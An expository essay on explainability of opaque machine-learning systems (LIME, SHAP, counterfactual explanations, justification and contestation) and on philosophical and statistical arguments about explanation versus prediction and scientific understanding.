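# Explainability: whether scientific understanding and automated decisions need it

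## What explanations of opaque systems are and what they are for

Explainability is the extent to which people can get an account of why a computer system gave its output. It became a research subject of its own because many systems that predict well, including some that help decide who gets a loan or a job, work in ways that nobody can follow step by step. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA called for work on systems that people could understand and trust. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) reports that DARPA's label for the subject, XAI ("explainable artificial intelligence"), has been widely used since.

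People disagree about whether opaque systems should have to be explainable, both in science and in automated decision-making. Scientists use models to predict crop yields or the shapes of proteins, and some doubt that a correct prediction has much scientific value if nobody can say why it is correct. Banks and public offices use models to make decisions about people, who may want explanations so they can check, accept or contest those decisions. People use the word "explanation" to mean several things, which confuses both debates.

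### Why a system can be opaque

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its steps from input to output. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) gives three reasons for opacity, following Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification. The owner may keep the system secret, as companies do with the programs that rank posts on social media. The person may lack the training to read the code, even if they have access to it. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built it.

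Disclosure removes secrecy, and a course in statistics or a good plain-language summary may make up for a lack of training, but these remedies do little about complexity. A deep neural network, the usual example, consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up weighted signals from other units and passes a signal on if the sum is high enough. By 2022 the largest networks had hundreds of billions of connections between units. An automatic training procedure sets the weights by correcting the network's mistakes on past data. The developers know how every unit works and which procedure set the weights, but they often cannot say what a given unit contributes to a given answer.

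Philosophers had met the problem earlier, in computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) gave the definition that most later work starts from. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. A secret formula is opaque to a customer, but may stop being so if it leaks. A simulation that runs through billions of operations is essentially opaque to every human being.

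Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition lets buyers and regulators compare methods, which they often need to do because they are usually choosing between a more opaque method and a less opaque one.

### One refusal, explained three ways

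Take a lender that scores each applicant by a formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

Income is in units of 10,000, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 5. One applicant earns 40,000 and has missed two payments, so her score is 8 − 6 = 2 and the lender refuses her.

The formula is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." The applicant can redo the sum. She can also work out what the lender would decide about her neighbour, which neither of the other two explanations below would let her do.

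A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit, or blame, for an output. It needs something to compare the applicant with. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment, for a score of 7. For a weighted sum like this one, the share of each input is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average:

- income: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2
- missed payments: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3

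The shares account for the whole difference between the average score and hers, since 7 − 2 − 3 = 2. But they depend on whom she is compared with. Suppose another applicant has the same income and one missed payment, scores 5 and gets the loan. If she is compared with that applicant, income's share is zero, and this attribution is also correct.

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as the form best suited to people subject to a decision, because they can understand it without knowing how the model works. The applicant has at least two such explanations. She would have got the loan with one missed payment fewer, for a score of 8 − 3 = 5, or with 15,000 more income, for a score of 11 − 6 = 5.

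The attribution does not contain this information. An applicant who read "income: −2" might reasonably try to raise her income to the average, but she would then score 10 − 6 = 4 and fail again.

Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest change that would alter the decision as the ideal counterfactual, but someone has to decide how to compare a missed payment with a sum of money. They suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input among all applicants. If incomes typically lie 20,000 from the median and missed payments lie one away, the extra 15,000 counts as 0.75 and the missed payment as 1, so the income change is smaller. A different spread could reverse the order. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since a person may be unable to make the smallest change.

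### When nobody can read the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that even a weighted sum becomes unreadable when hundreds of inputs contribute to it. A neural network is much harder to read. The usual recourse is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the fact for a model that people cannot follow directly. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both return feature attributions.

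Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to work on any model, since it uses only the model's outputs. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network that has 200 inputs. For the refused applicant, LIME generates some thousands of altered applications, with a different income here or a missed payment removed there, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum, limited to a handful of inputs, to the network's answers, and counts the alterations closest to the real application most heavily. The weights of that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

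L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* matches the network *f* in the neighbourhood π of the applicant, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The cost is small: with 5,000 altered inputs, a laptop explained one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds.

The fit is good only near the case being explained, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point and be far from it elsewhere. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) conclude in *Justifiability and AI* that the weights reported to one applicant would therefore differ from those reported to another.

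SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, extends the calculation that gave −2 and −3. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs 10 dollars, and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, it costs 15, and adding Alice costs another 5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is 7.50 dollars and Bob's is 12.50.

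SHAP treats the inputs as the players. It starts from the model's average output, fills in the applicant's real values one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. The order makes no difference with the lender's formula, because a missed payment takes off three points at any income. It does matter in a network that penalizes missed payments more heavily when the applicant is poor. Twenty inputs give more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the averages from a sample.

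Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing credit for a model's output among its inputs meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get no credit, and an input must not get less credit in a second model where its effect is at least as large as in the first. The proof does not fully settle how to divide the credit, because the shares depend on what the model would output with an input missing, and there is more than one defensible answer to that.

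Babic and colleagues make a more basic complaint about both methods. The fitted sum is a different calculation from the one the network performed, so they argue that it is a rationalisation of the output. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely learn from idealised models that they know misdescribe their targets in some respects. The reply seems right in principle, but it leaves open how good a particular explanation is. That depends on its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it describes what the model does.

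### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A perfectly faithful explanation of the lender's formula shows that it deducts three points for each missed payment, but not why people fail to repay loans. Perhaps people miss payments because they have lost their jobs, and losing their jobs also leads them to default. Explaining a model's output is therefore different from explaining a phenomenon in the world. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) describes the same contrast as one between understanding a model and understanding something *with* a model.

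In older kinds of science the two came close together. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher, Laura, who has data on Portuguese school pupils and predicts their mathematics grade, out of 20, from their grade in Portuguese:

mathematics = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

Each number describes something about pupils. The first is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese, and the second is the difference in mathematics grade associated with one more point in Portuguese. Laura then trains a neural network on all the recorded attributes. Its mean squared error on new pupils is 8.9, against 16.0 for the formula, although the comparison favours the network because the formula used only one attribute. No single weight in the network corresponds to anything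 about pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that scientists have to study the behaviour of the network as a whole, with methods designed for that purpose. They argue that many existing methods fail to separate checking a model from learning about the world. Even the right methods reveal only associations unless the scientist adds assumptions about causes.

The choice of method can matter a good deal, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. When SHAP leaves out an input, it has to fill in a value for it. It can draw that value from the whole population, ignoring the inputs already filled in, or only from people who resemble this person on those inputs. Chen and colleagues used US health survey data on 25,535 people to train a model that predicted death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist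 size but not body mass index. The first option gave body mass index no credit, which correctly describes the model, while the second gave it some because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs.

Chen and colleagues then tried each option on two tasks. With data from a lending site, they replaced applicants' values with the average, one at a time, in the order each option ranked them. Following the first option's ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. For the other task, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the second option's ranking recovered more of the 40. Because they simulated the response, they knew the true answer, which a working biologist would not. Still, the results show that the best attribution method can depend on whether the thing to explain is a bank's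 model or a disease.

### What people want explanations for

People accept many automatic systems that give no explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They hold that explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied and tested the problem well enough in real use to trust the system. They think explanation is needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, "be fair to applicants" and "give us knowledge" are incomplete instructions, unlike "predict the grade".

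One purpose of explaining an opaque system is scientific understanding. Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another well enough to reason about new cases. This requires an explanation of the phenomenon being studied, so an explanation of a model helps only to the extent that the model captures that phenomenon.

An engineer looking for errors needs to know what the model does, especially where it doesn't match reality. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. Using the explanation method LIME, they found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy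 figure didn't reveal the problem. This is perhaps the least controversial use of post-hoc explanations, because the engineer can check the suspicion by deleting the headers and running the program again, so a misleading explanation wastes little time.

Justification means grounds for thinking that a decision, or the use of a system, is right. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish it from explanation, which describes how a decision came about, whereas a justification offers reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. The applicant may know the lender's formula and still ask why a missed payment should take off three points. An answer would have to draw on something outside the formula, such as repayment records or a view about fair lending. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully public procedure for allocating donated organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red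 sports car. Nobody could justify the outcome, even though everyone could explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu treat justifiability as a separate goal, which they define as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct.

Researchers disagree about how far a justification can be independent of an explanation. Fleisher argues that a lender that tells an applicant her income was too low has given her what it owes her only if low income actually led to the decision. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which actually move the decision-maker, from normative reasons, which justify the act, and they think normative reasons suffice.

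*Recourse* is knowing what to change to get a better decision next time. *Contestation* is challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for it to be reversed. The applicant's first counterfactual, "15,000 more income", helps with recourse if she can earn that much more. The second, "one missed payment fewer", does not, because she cannot go back and pay on time. But if the bank recorded one of the two missed payments by mistake, she can use this counterfactual to contest the refusal.

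She might also contest the formula itself, and then no counterfactual would be enough. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contestation requires openness about both the system and the rationale for it. Contestation also requires somebody to complain to, which a lender could fail to provide even if its explanations were flawless. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which serves understanding, from contestability, which lets people challenge and appeal. Alfrink et al. describe contestable systems as open to human intervention throughout their life, from design onwards.

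Counterfactuals can also reveal grounds for complaint that the applicant did not suspect. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance test and their race. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. For the Black students in their examples, the answers included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that a prediction was independent of it, because a counterfactual mentions only some of the inputs that affect an output.

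### Good grounds and mere acceptance

An explanation can give people good grounds for a decision, or it can simply make them accept it. Much of the literature does not distinguish between these effects and calls both trust. In arguing for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues cite findings that explanations increased people's acceptance of film recommendations. These findings suggest that explanations persuade people, but they are not evidence that the recommendations were good.

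We can tell the two apart by looking at what happens when the system is wrong. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, and so makes 70 correct decisions. If explanations lead her to accept 75 right ones and only 4 wrong ones, she makes 91 correct decisions, and the explanations have given her grounds. If they lead her to accept 75 right ones and 18 wrong ones, she makes 77, which is more than 70 but fewer than the 80 she would have made by accepting everything unread. She also catches only 2 of the 20 errors, down from 10 without explanations.

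The refused applicant usually cannot find out whether the refusal was right. If an explanation satisfies her, it may have shown her that the decision was sound, or it may have led her not to file an appeal she would have won.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Claims about explanations come with very different kinds of support.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
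|---|---|---|
| Philosophical and moral argument | What would count as understanding, and what do institutions owe the people they decide about? | Does any existing method supply it? |
| Mathematical results | What can no method guarantee? One topic is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that disagree about the same person. | How often does the problem arise in practice? |
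| Technical tests | Is an explanation faithful to the model? | Does a faithful explanation help anybody? |
| Experiments with people | Do explanations change judgments, and for the better? | Would the effect survive in a real workplace? |
| Cases from science | Have researchers learned something from an opaque model, and how? | How typical are the successes? |
| Law | What must institutions provide, including any legal right to an explanation? | Do people benefit from what they get? |
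| Records of deployed systems | What went wrong or right, and who noticed? | Would an explanation have changed the outcome? |

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort these tests and experiments into three grades. The most demanding measures whether explanations help real users do their real task better, for instance whether they help doctors make diagnoses. A less demanding kind gives ordinary volunteers a simplified task, such as predicting from an explanation what the model will output. The least demanding involves no people and scores explanations by a stand-in for quality, such as the number of inputs they mention. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept stand-ins mainly where experiments with people have already validated them, so a shorter explanation counts as better only if someone has shown that people do better with it.

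## Philosophical and statistical arguments that explaining differs from predicting

Some opaque systems predict very well. Whether a good prediction lacks anything depends partly on how much predicting differs from explaining. In the mid-twentieth century, the leading theory of scientific explanation treated the two as nearly the same. Philosophers attacked that theory with a few simple counterexamples, and statisticians later found that the true model and the model that predicts best can differ.

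### Explanation as deduction from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and gives the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. This explanation combines facts about the case (a glass tube, partly filled with mercury, in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The facts and laws together logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

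Philosophers call this the *deductive-nomological* model of explanation, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

- The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must need them.
- Observation or experiment must be able, at least in principle, to test the premises.
- The premises must be true.

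An argument that meets these conditions explains the mercury's movement if given afterwards and predicts it if given beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim considered this difference merely "of a pragmatic character". They also held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By that standard, a burst tyre does not fully explain why a speeding car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst alone. Their view became known as the *symmetry thesis*.

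Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, split the thesis into two claims. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, because he thought an explanation must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. He left open the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, partly because of an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. Tests on many pieces of metal may justify the prediction that the next piece's electrical resistance will rise when it is heated, but the results do not explain why it rises.

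An opaque system that has learned from past cases seems to predict new ones in much the same way, directly from those cases and without stating a law. So even Hempel's theory, which closely linked explanation and prediction, gives little reason to treat the system's outputs as explanations. Hempel did note that, under some theories of probability, such predictions rest on an unstated statistical law, which would make them incomplete explanations.

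### A barometer, a flagpole and a disease

The barometer example is the standard objection to the claim that good predictions explain. Suppose it were a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer falls sharply. A forecaster could then deduce from that law and a sharp fall today that a storm is coming, and the deduction would meet all four conditions. But Salmon points out in *The Second Decade (1958-67)* that the fall does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

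Hempel discussed a similar case, Koplik spots, which are small white spots inside the cheeks that appear before the later symptoms of measles. Doctors can use them to predict a fever, but nobody would say that a patient had a fever *because* he had the spots. Hempel suspected that this was because the supposed law, that the later symptoms always follow the spots, is not strictly true. A local injection of a little measles virus might produce the spots without the full disease.

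That reply does not work for a flagpole, an example Salmon credits to Sylvain Bromberger. Take a 10-metre pole on level ground, with the sun 26.6 degrees above the horizon. The tangent of that angle is 0.5, and light travels in straight lines, so

shadow = height ÷ 0.5 = 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 metres

This deduction explains the length of the shadow. Someone who has measured the shadow can also run the calculation backwards to find the height of the pole, 0.5 × 20 = 10 metres. But this doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high, which presumably has to do with whoever ordered it. Both deductions use the same law, so the law can't be the reason the second one fails to explain.

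Michael Scriven argued against the other claim, that every good explanation could have served as a prediction. Syphilis is the only cause of the disease paresis, so, Scriven argued, a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to his earlier syphilis. Yet only a small percentage of syphilis patients develop paresis. If 5 in 100 did, a doctor who predicted "no paresis" for all 100 would be right about 95 of them and wrong about the 5 whose paresis syphilis explains.

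Hempel replied that a necessary condition for an event does not, in general, explain it. Otherwise we could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by saying he had bought a ticket. He thought cases like Scriven's leave out part of the explanation. Strong ultraviolet light often does not cause skin cancer, so when it does, the full explanation must add that the person was sensitive to radiation. Doctors may learn of the sensitivity only from the cancer, but if they had known of it earlier, they could have predicted the cancer.

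Whether syphilis explains a patient's paresis depends on whom he is compared with. It explains why he has paresis when his healthy brother does not, but not why he has it when most other syphilis patients don't. Hempel wanted explanations to answer the second question too, which seems a stricter demand than doctors usually make. The paresis case is therefore less decisive than the flagpole case, because it relies on a judgment about explanation that Hempel did not share. The flagpole case relies only on the judgment that a shadow does not explain the height of the pole that casts it, which few people dispute. According to *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (Douglas, 2009), most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s.

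### Causes and interventions

The obvious response to these cases is that explanations cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and the barometer does not cause the storm. Hempel thought the idea of a cause itself needed analysis, so this response would not have helped him much, and his successors had to say what a cause is.

Wesley Salmon first tried to do so with probabilities. In his *statistical relevance* model, a factor C helps to explain an outcome B in a population A only if it makes a difference to the probability of B:

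P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Salmon's example was John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. No man who regularly takes the pills gets pregnant, so Jones's case follows by deduction. But the pills do not explain it, because the probability of pregnancy among men is zero with or without them. Under Salmon's model, syphilis can explain paresis even though it raises the probability of paresis only from zero to a small number. Salmon did not require a high probability, which he wrote "per se has no particular virtue".

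However, probabilities do not fully determine causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes this difficulty, which the barometer illustrates. Atmospheric pressure might move the needle and also bring the storm or, less plausibly, the needle might move the pressure, which then brings the storm. Under both hypotheses, the needle's reading and the storm are correlated overall but not among days with the same pressure, so no record of these three quantities alone could show which hypothesis is right.

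Salmon later gave up the purely statistical approach and looked for causes in physical processes. A causal process can carry a mark, as when someone scuffs a baseball and the scuff travels with the ball. A moving shadow can't, because a bump added to its edge at one place vanishes further on unless someone keeps adding it. On this account, we explain an event by tracing the processes that led to it and the points where they met and changed one another. Sunlight travels to the flagpole and the pole blocks it, but no process runs from the shadow back to the pole. However, it is hard to tell from this account which features of a process matter. Jones's body absorbs the pills, so a causal process runs from the pills to Jones, even though they are irrelevant to his not being pregnant.

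The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives James Woodward's 2003 definition of causation: C causes E if and only if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E or the probability of E. An *intervention* is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C. A randomised experiment is the usual model. On this account, an explanation must both imply that the event happened and show how it would have differed if the cause had been different. Woodward calls this answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

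The flagpole passes this test in only one direction. Sawing 2 metres off the pole shortens the shadow to 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 metres, as the formula predicts. Shining a lamp on the last 4 metres of the original shadow also shortens it to 16 metres. The backward calculation then gives a height of 8 metres, but the pole is still 10 metres high. Hempel had reasoned similarly about measles when he imagined producing the spots by injection and asked whether the disease would follow.

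Suppose that over 1,000 days the barometer falls sharply on 100, and that storms follow on 80 of those days and on 10 of the other 900. The chance of a storm after a sharp fall is then 80%. If a forecaster put the barometer in a chamber and lowered the needle every day by pumping out air, storms would still come on 90 days in 1,000, or 9%. The 80% is correct as a forecast from the barometer's ordinary readings, but badly wrong as an estimate of how often storms would come if she lowered the needle herself. She could not discover this by improving her forecasts, because the records include no days on which somebody moved the needle. A lender whose model predicts default from missed payments has the same problem if it wants to know whether letting customers skip a payment would make them default more often.

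Woodward's account also allows for the limits of causal claims. A spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched, but only until the stretching damages the spring. A formula that holds under a wider range of interventions can be used to answer more questions, so explanations can be better or worse by degrees.

Defenders of prediction can fairly reply that the result of an intervention is also something one can predict, and that a system trained on enough experiments might predict such results well even if nobody could follow its steps. Woodward's account most sharply separates predicting what will happen if we leave things alone from predicting what will happen if we change them. Accuracy at one is weak evidence of accuracy at the other. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites research in which large models trained on single-cell data did no better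 than simpler baselines at predicting the effects of disturbing the cells. That finding concerns particular models, and more experimental data might change it.

### Two cultures of statistics

Statisticians came to a similar distinction through their own practice. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described one group that assumes a particular kind of random process produced the data, and another that treats the process as unknown and uses whatever algorithm works. He criticized statisticians for relying almost exclusively on the first approach. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) quotes Breiman's advice to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

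Shmueli found a similar imbalance among researchers who use statistics. She and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in the two top journals on information systems. Only 52 were empirical papers that made claims about prediction, and only seven of those built or tested their predictions properly. A common mistake was to judge a model's predictive power by how well it fitted the data used to build it, when a fair test requires new data.

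She defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as their use to predict new observations. The two differ partly because theories are about things that nobody can measure directly. According to one theory of online shopping, the perceived usefulness of a website makes people intend to buy from it, but a researcher has only questionnaire answers as a measure of perceived usefulness. A researcher testing the theory wants a formula that matches it as closely as possible, and the answers are a means to that end. Someone who only wants to predict cares about the measured quantities themselves and can use any formula that links them well.

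Explaining and predicting can call for different inputs. Shmueli notes that the barrel in which a wine ages may help explain its quality, but nobody can use it to predict the quality while the grapes are still on the vine. A variable can also be useful for prediction without causing the outcome. Missing entries in a company's financial statements may help reveal fraud, although an analyst testing a causal theory would usually regard missing data as a nuisance.

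### When leaving out a true cause helps

One might still expect the true model, with all the right causes in it, to be the best predictor. Shmueli shows that it need not be. For a new case, the average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

*Noise* is the variation in outcomes that would remain even if we knew the true formula exactly. *Bias* is the error that comes from using a formula of the wrong form. *Variance* measures how much the predictions would change if we estimated the formula from a different sample. A scientist testing a theory tries above all to keep bias down. A forecaster wants the smallest total error, and can accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more.

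Suppose that crop yield really depends on rainfall and on nitrogen in the soil:

yield = *a* × rainfall + 1 × nitrogen + noise

The noise has a variance of 4. A researcher has measurements from 25 fields but does not know either coefficient. She can estimate both, or leave nitrogen out and predict from rainfall alone.

Leaving out nitrogen creates bias, but rainfall can make up for part of the loss if nitrogen tends to rise or fall with rainfall. The remaining bias comes from the variation in nitrogen that rainfall does not account for. Suppose this variation, squared and summed over the 25 fields, is 2.5. The average squared bias is then 2.5 times the square of nitrogen's true coefficient, divided by the number of fields: 1² × 2.5 ÷ 25 = 0.10.

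Leaving nitrogen out also means one coefficient fewer to estimate. Each estimated coefficient adds, on average, the noise variance divided by the number of fields: 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16. For new harvests under the same 25 combinations of rainfall and nitrogen, the average errors are:

| Part of the error | Rainfall and nitrogen | Rainfall only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Squared bias | 0.00 | 0.10 |
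| Variance | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Total | 4.32 | 4.26 |

The false model predicts better. In general, dropping one variable pays when

σ² > β² × S

where σ² is the noise variance, β is the true coefficient of the dropped variable, and S is the sum of squares that the remaining variables leave unaccounted for. Here 4 is greater than 2.5. The trade is most likely to pay when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the dropped cause has a weak effect, or the inputs are strongly correlated with one another.

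A farmer who concluded from this that nitrogen does nothing would be wrong, because an extra unit of it still adds a unit of yield. If wetter fields tend to be richer in nitrogen, the rainfall coefficient will also include some of nitrogen's effect and so overstate how much irrigation would help. The model that forecasts the harvest better is therefore less useful for deciding how to improve it.

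This is a mathematical result, so anyone who accepts its assumptions must accept that the best predictor may not be the truest model. But the algebra doesn't show how often the two differ in practice, or by how much. In the example the gain is only 0.06, less than 1.5% of the total error, and it would disappear with a larger sample. Each additional field like the first 25 would raise S by 0.1. At 40 fields S would reach 4 and the two models would predict equally well, and beyond that the true model would predict better. Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa, who observe that finding the true structure and predicting well might not differ significantly with unlimited or noiseless data.

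More data reduce the variance, and so reduce the advantage of leaving out a true cause. They don't solve the barometer problem, because more records of needles and storms would only make the 80% estimate more precise, and it would still be the wrong answer to the question about moving the needle. A developer who trains an opaque system on millions of cases can perhaps ignore the problem of the 25 fields, but still faces the barometer problem.

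### What explanations do for prediction

Neither Shmueli nor Douglas concludes that scientists should neglect either explanation or prediction. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions and wants researchers to report both. Ptolemy's astronomy had high predictive accuracy but low explanatory power, since sailors long navigated by it although its picture of the heavens was wrong. Shmueli also thinks models that predict without explaining are useful to science, because they show roughly how predictable a phenomenon is. If a theory predicts much worse than the best algorithm, there is probably something left to discover.

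Douglas goes further and argues that explanations belong in science because they produce new predictions. On her view, an explanation needs to help us think of other things to look for, and what we find then tests it. This differs from the symmetry thesis, which required an explanation to predict the event it explained. She does not count a story about how the leopard got its spots as scientific, because it gives us either nothing further to check or predictions that quickly fail.

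Hempel's own book gives an example from Galileo. Gunners already knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest when aimed at 45 degrees. Galileo deduced this from his laws of motion. The same laws implied that shots aimed equally far above and below 45 degrees, say at 40 and 50, travel equally far, which perhaps nobody had observed. A gunner who wanted only the greatest range didn't need the theory, but he could use it to make predictions about shots he had never tried.

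Douglas's second reason for tying explanation to prediction is that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. She cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that it can come from overconfidence and hindsight. Once we know how something turned out, we easily find a story that seems to make sense of it. A prediction is harder to fudge, because the scientist has to make it before she has the result.

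Douglas's argument can seem too demanding if, as Shmueli says, nobody can test the predictive accuracy of some scientific advances, such as Darwin's theory of evolution. Douglas disagrees about evolution, because the theory implies which fossils should turn up together (no humans with *Tyrannosaurus rex*) and how similar the genes of different species should be. They may be using different standards, since Shmueli usually means measured accuracy on new data and Douglas means any testable consequence. It is hard to think of a respected theory that makes no predictions in Douglas's looser sense.

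A more serious difficulty is that Douglas's account makes the value of explanations depend on our limitations. In 1978 Salmon argued that a being who could predict everything would still lack explanations, but he later wrote that such a being would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas replies that we are not such beings and need explanations to cope with a complicated world. If machines supplied the new predictions, that reason for valuing explanations would be weaker.

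How much it loses depends on whether their predictions extend to new kinds of case, as those of a good explanation do. Newton's laws cover cannonballs and meteorites as well as planets. Posner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vafa and others trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but tests showed that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics, so their success with planets is no evidence that they would predict a cannonball's path correctly.

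Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two aims in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They classify research by whether it tries to estimate the effects of particular factors or to predict outcomes, and by whether it deals with the world as it was when the data were collected or with a world that someone has changed. Applied to the farm, this gives four kinds of study. A descriptive study reports how strongly nitrogen and yield are associated, and an explanatory study estimates how much an extra unit of nitrogen changes the yield. A predictive study forecasts next year's harvest if farmers carry on as before. The fourth kind, which they call *integrative* modelling, would forecast the harvest after every farm in the region had switched to a new fertiliser, and would then check the forecast against the actual harvest.

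Integrative modelling answers the barometer objection, because a model that only tracked correlations would tend to fail when tested on the effects of a change. It is also much harder, since somebody has to make the change or find a place where it has already happened. The definition does not require people to be able to follow the model. An opaque network that correctly forecast the effects of new fertilisers would qualify, though its users might still not understand anything about crops.

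## Philosophical arguments about whether opaque models can give scientific understanding

Whether users of such a network would understand anything about crops depends on what understanding requires. Philosophers of science disagree about that, and their disagreement underlies much of the later dispute over machine learning.

### What understanding requires

The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt argues that understanding depends on a skill. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory they find intelligible, and if the explanation is consistent and fits the observations. A theory is *intelligible* to them if they can see roughly what it implies without exact calculation. One of his examples is the kinetic theory of gases, which describes a gas as many molecules that push on the walls of their container by hitting them. Someone who grasps this picture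 can see without equations that squeezing the gas raises the pressure, and that heating it does too, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

Nobody can reason about a deep network in this way. Even its developers usually have to run it to learn how a changed input will affect the output. But de Regt's criterion applies to the theory that does the explaining, so a scientist can still meet it if she takes a clue from a network and then explains the finding with a theory she grasps.

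Other philosophers, such as Kareem Khalifa, measure understanding by how close a person comes to knowing a correct explanation. A follower of Ptolemy, who reasoned fluently about the planets from a wrong model of the heavens, had the kind of skill de Regt describes but understood little by Khalifa's stricter standard.

The stricter view, that understanding requires truth, has trouble with falsehoods that scientists keep on purpose. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, but no real gas is like this. Catherine Elgin argues that such an assumption can be "true enough" because the law, though false of nitrogen, shows a pattern that nitrogen follows at ordinary pressures. Her argument also gives opaque models some support, but the support is limited because physicists know which assumptions of the gas law are false and at what pressures this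 begins to matter, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a deep network.

In his 2009 essay *Understanding without Explanation*, Peter Lipton identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes, and argued that people can get these benefits in other ways. Someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may come to see why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards, even if they can't put the reason into words. If Lipton is right, a neural network's users might understand something even though the network gives no explanation. But users normally see only the network's outputs, whereas someone watching the mechanical model can see its planets move.

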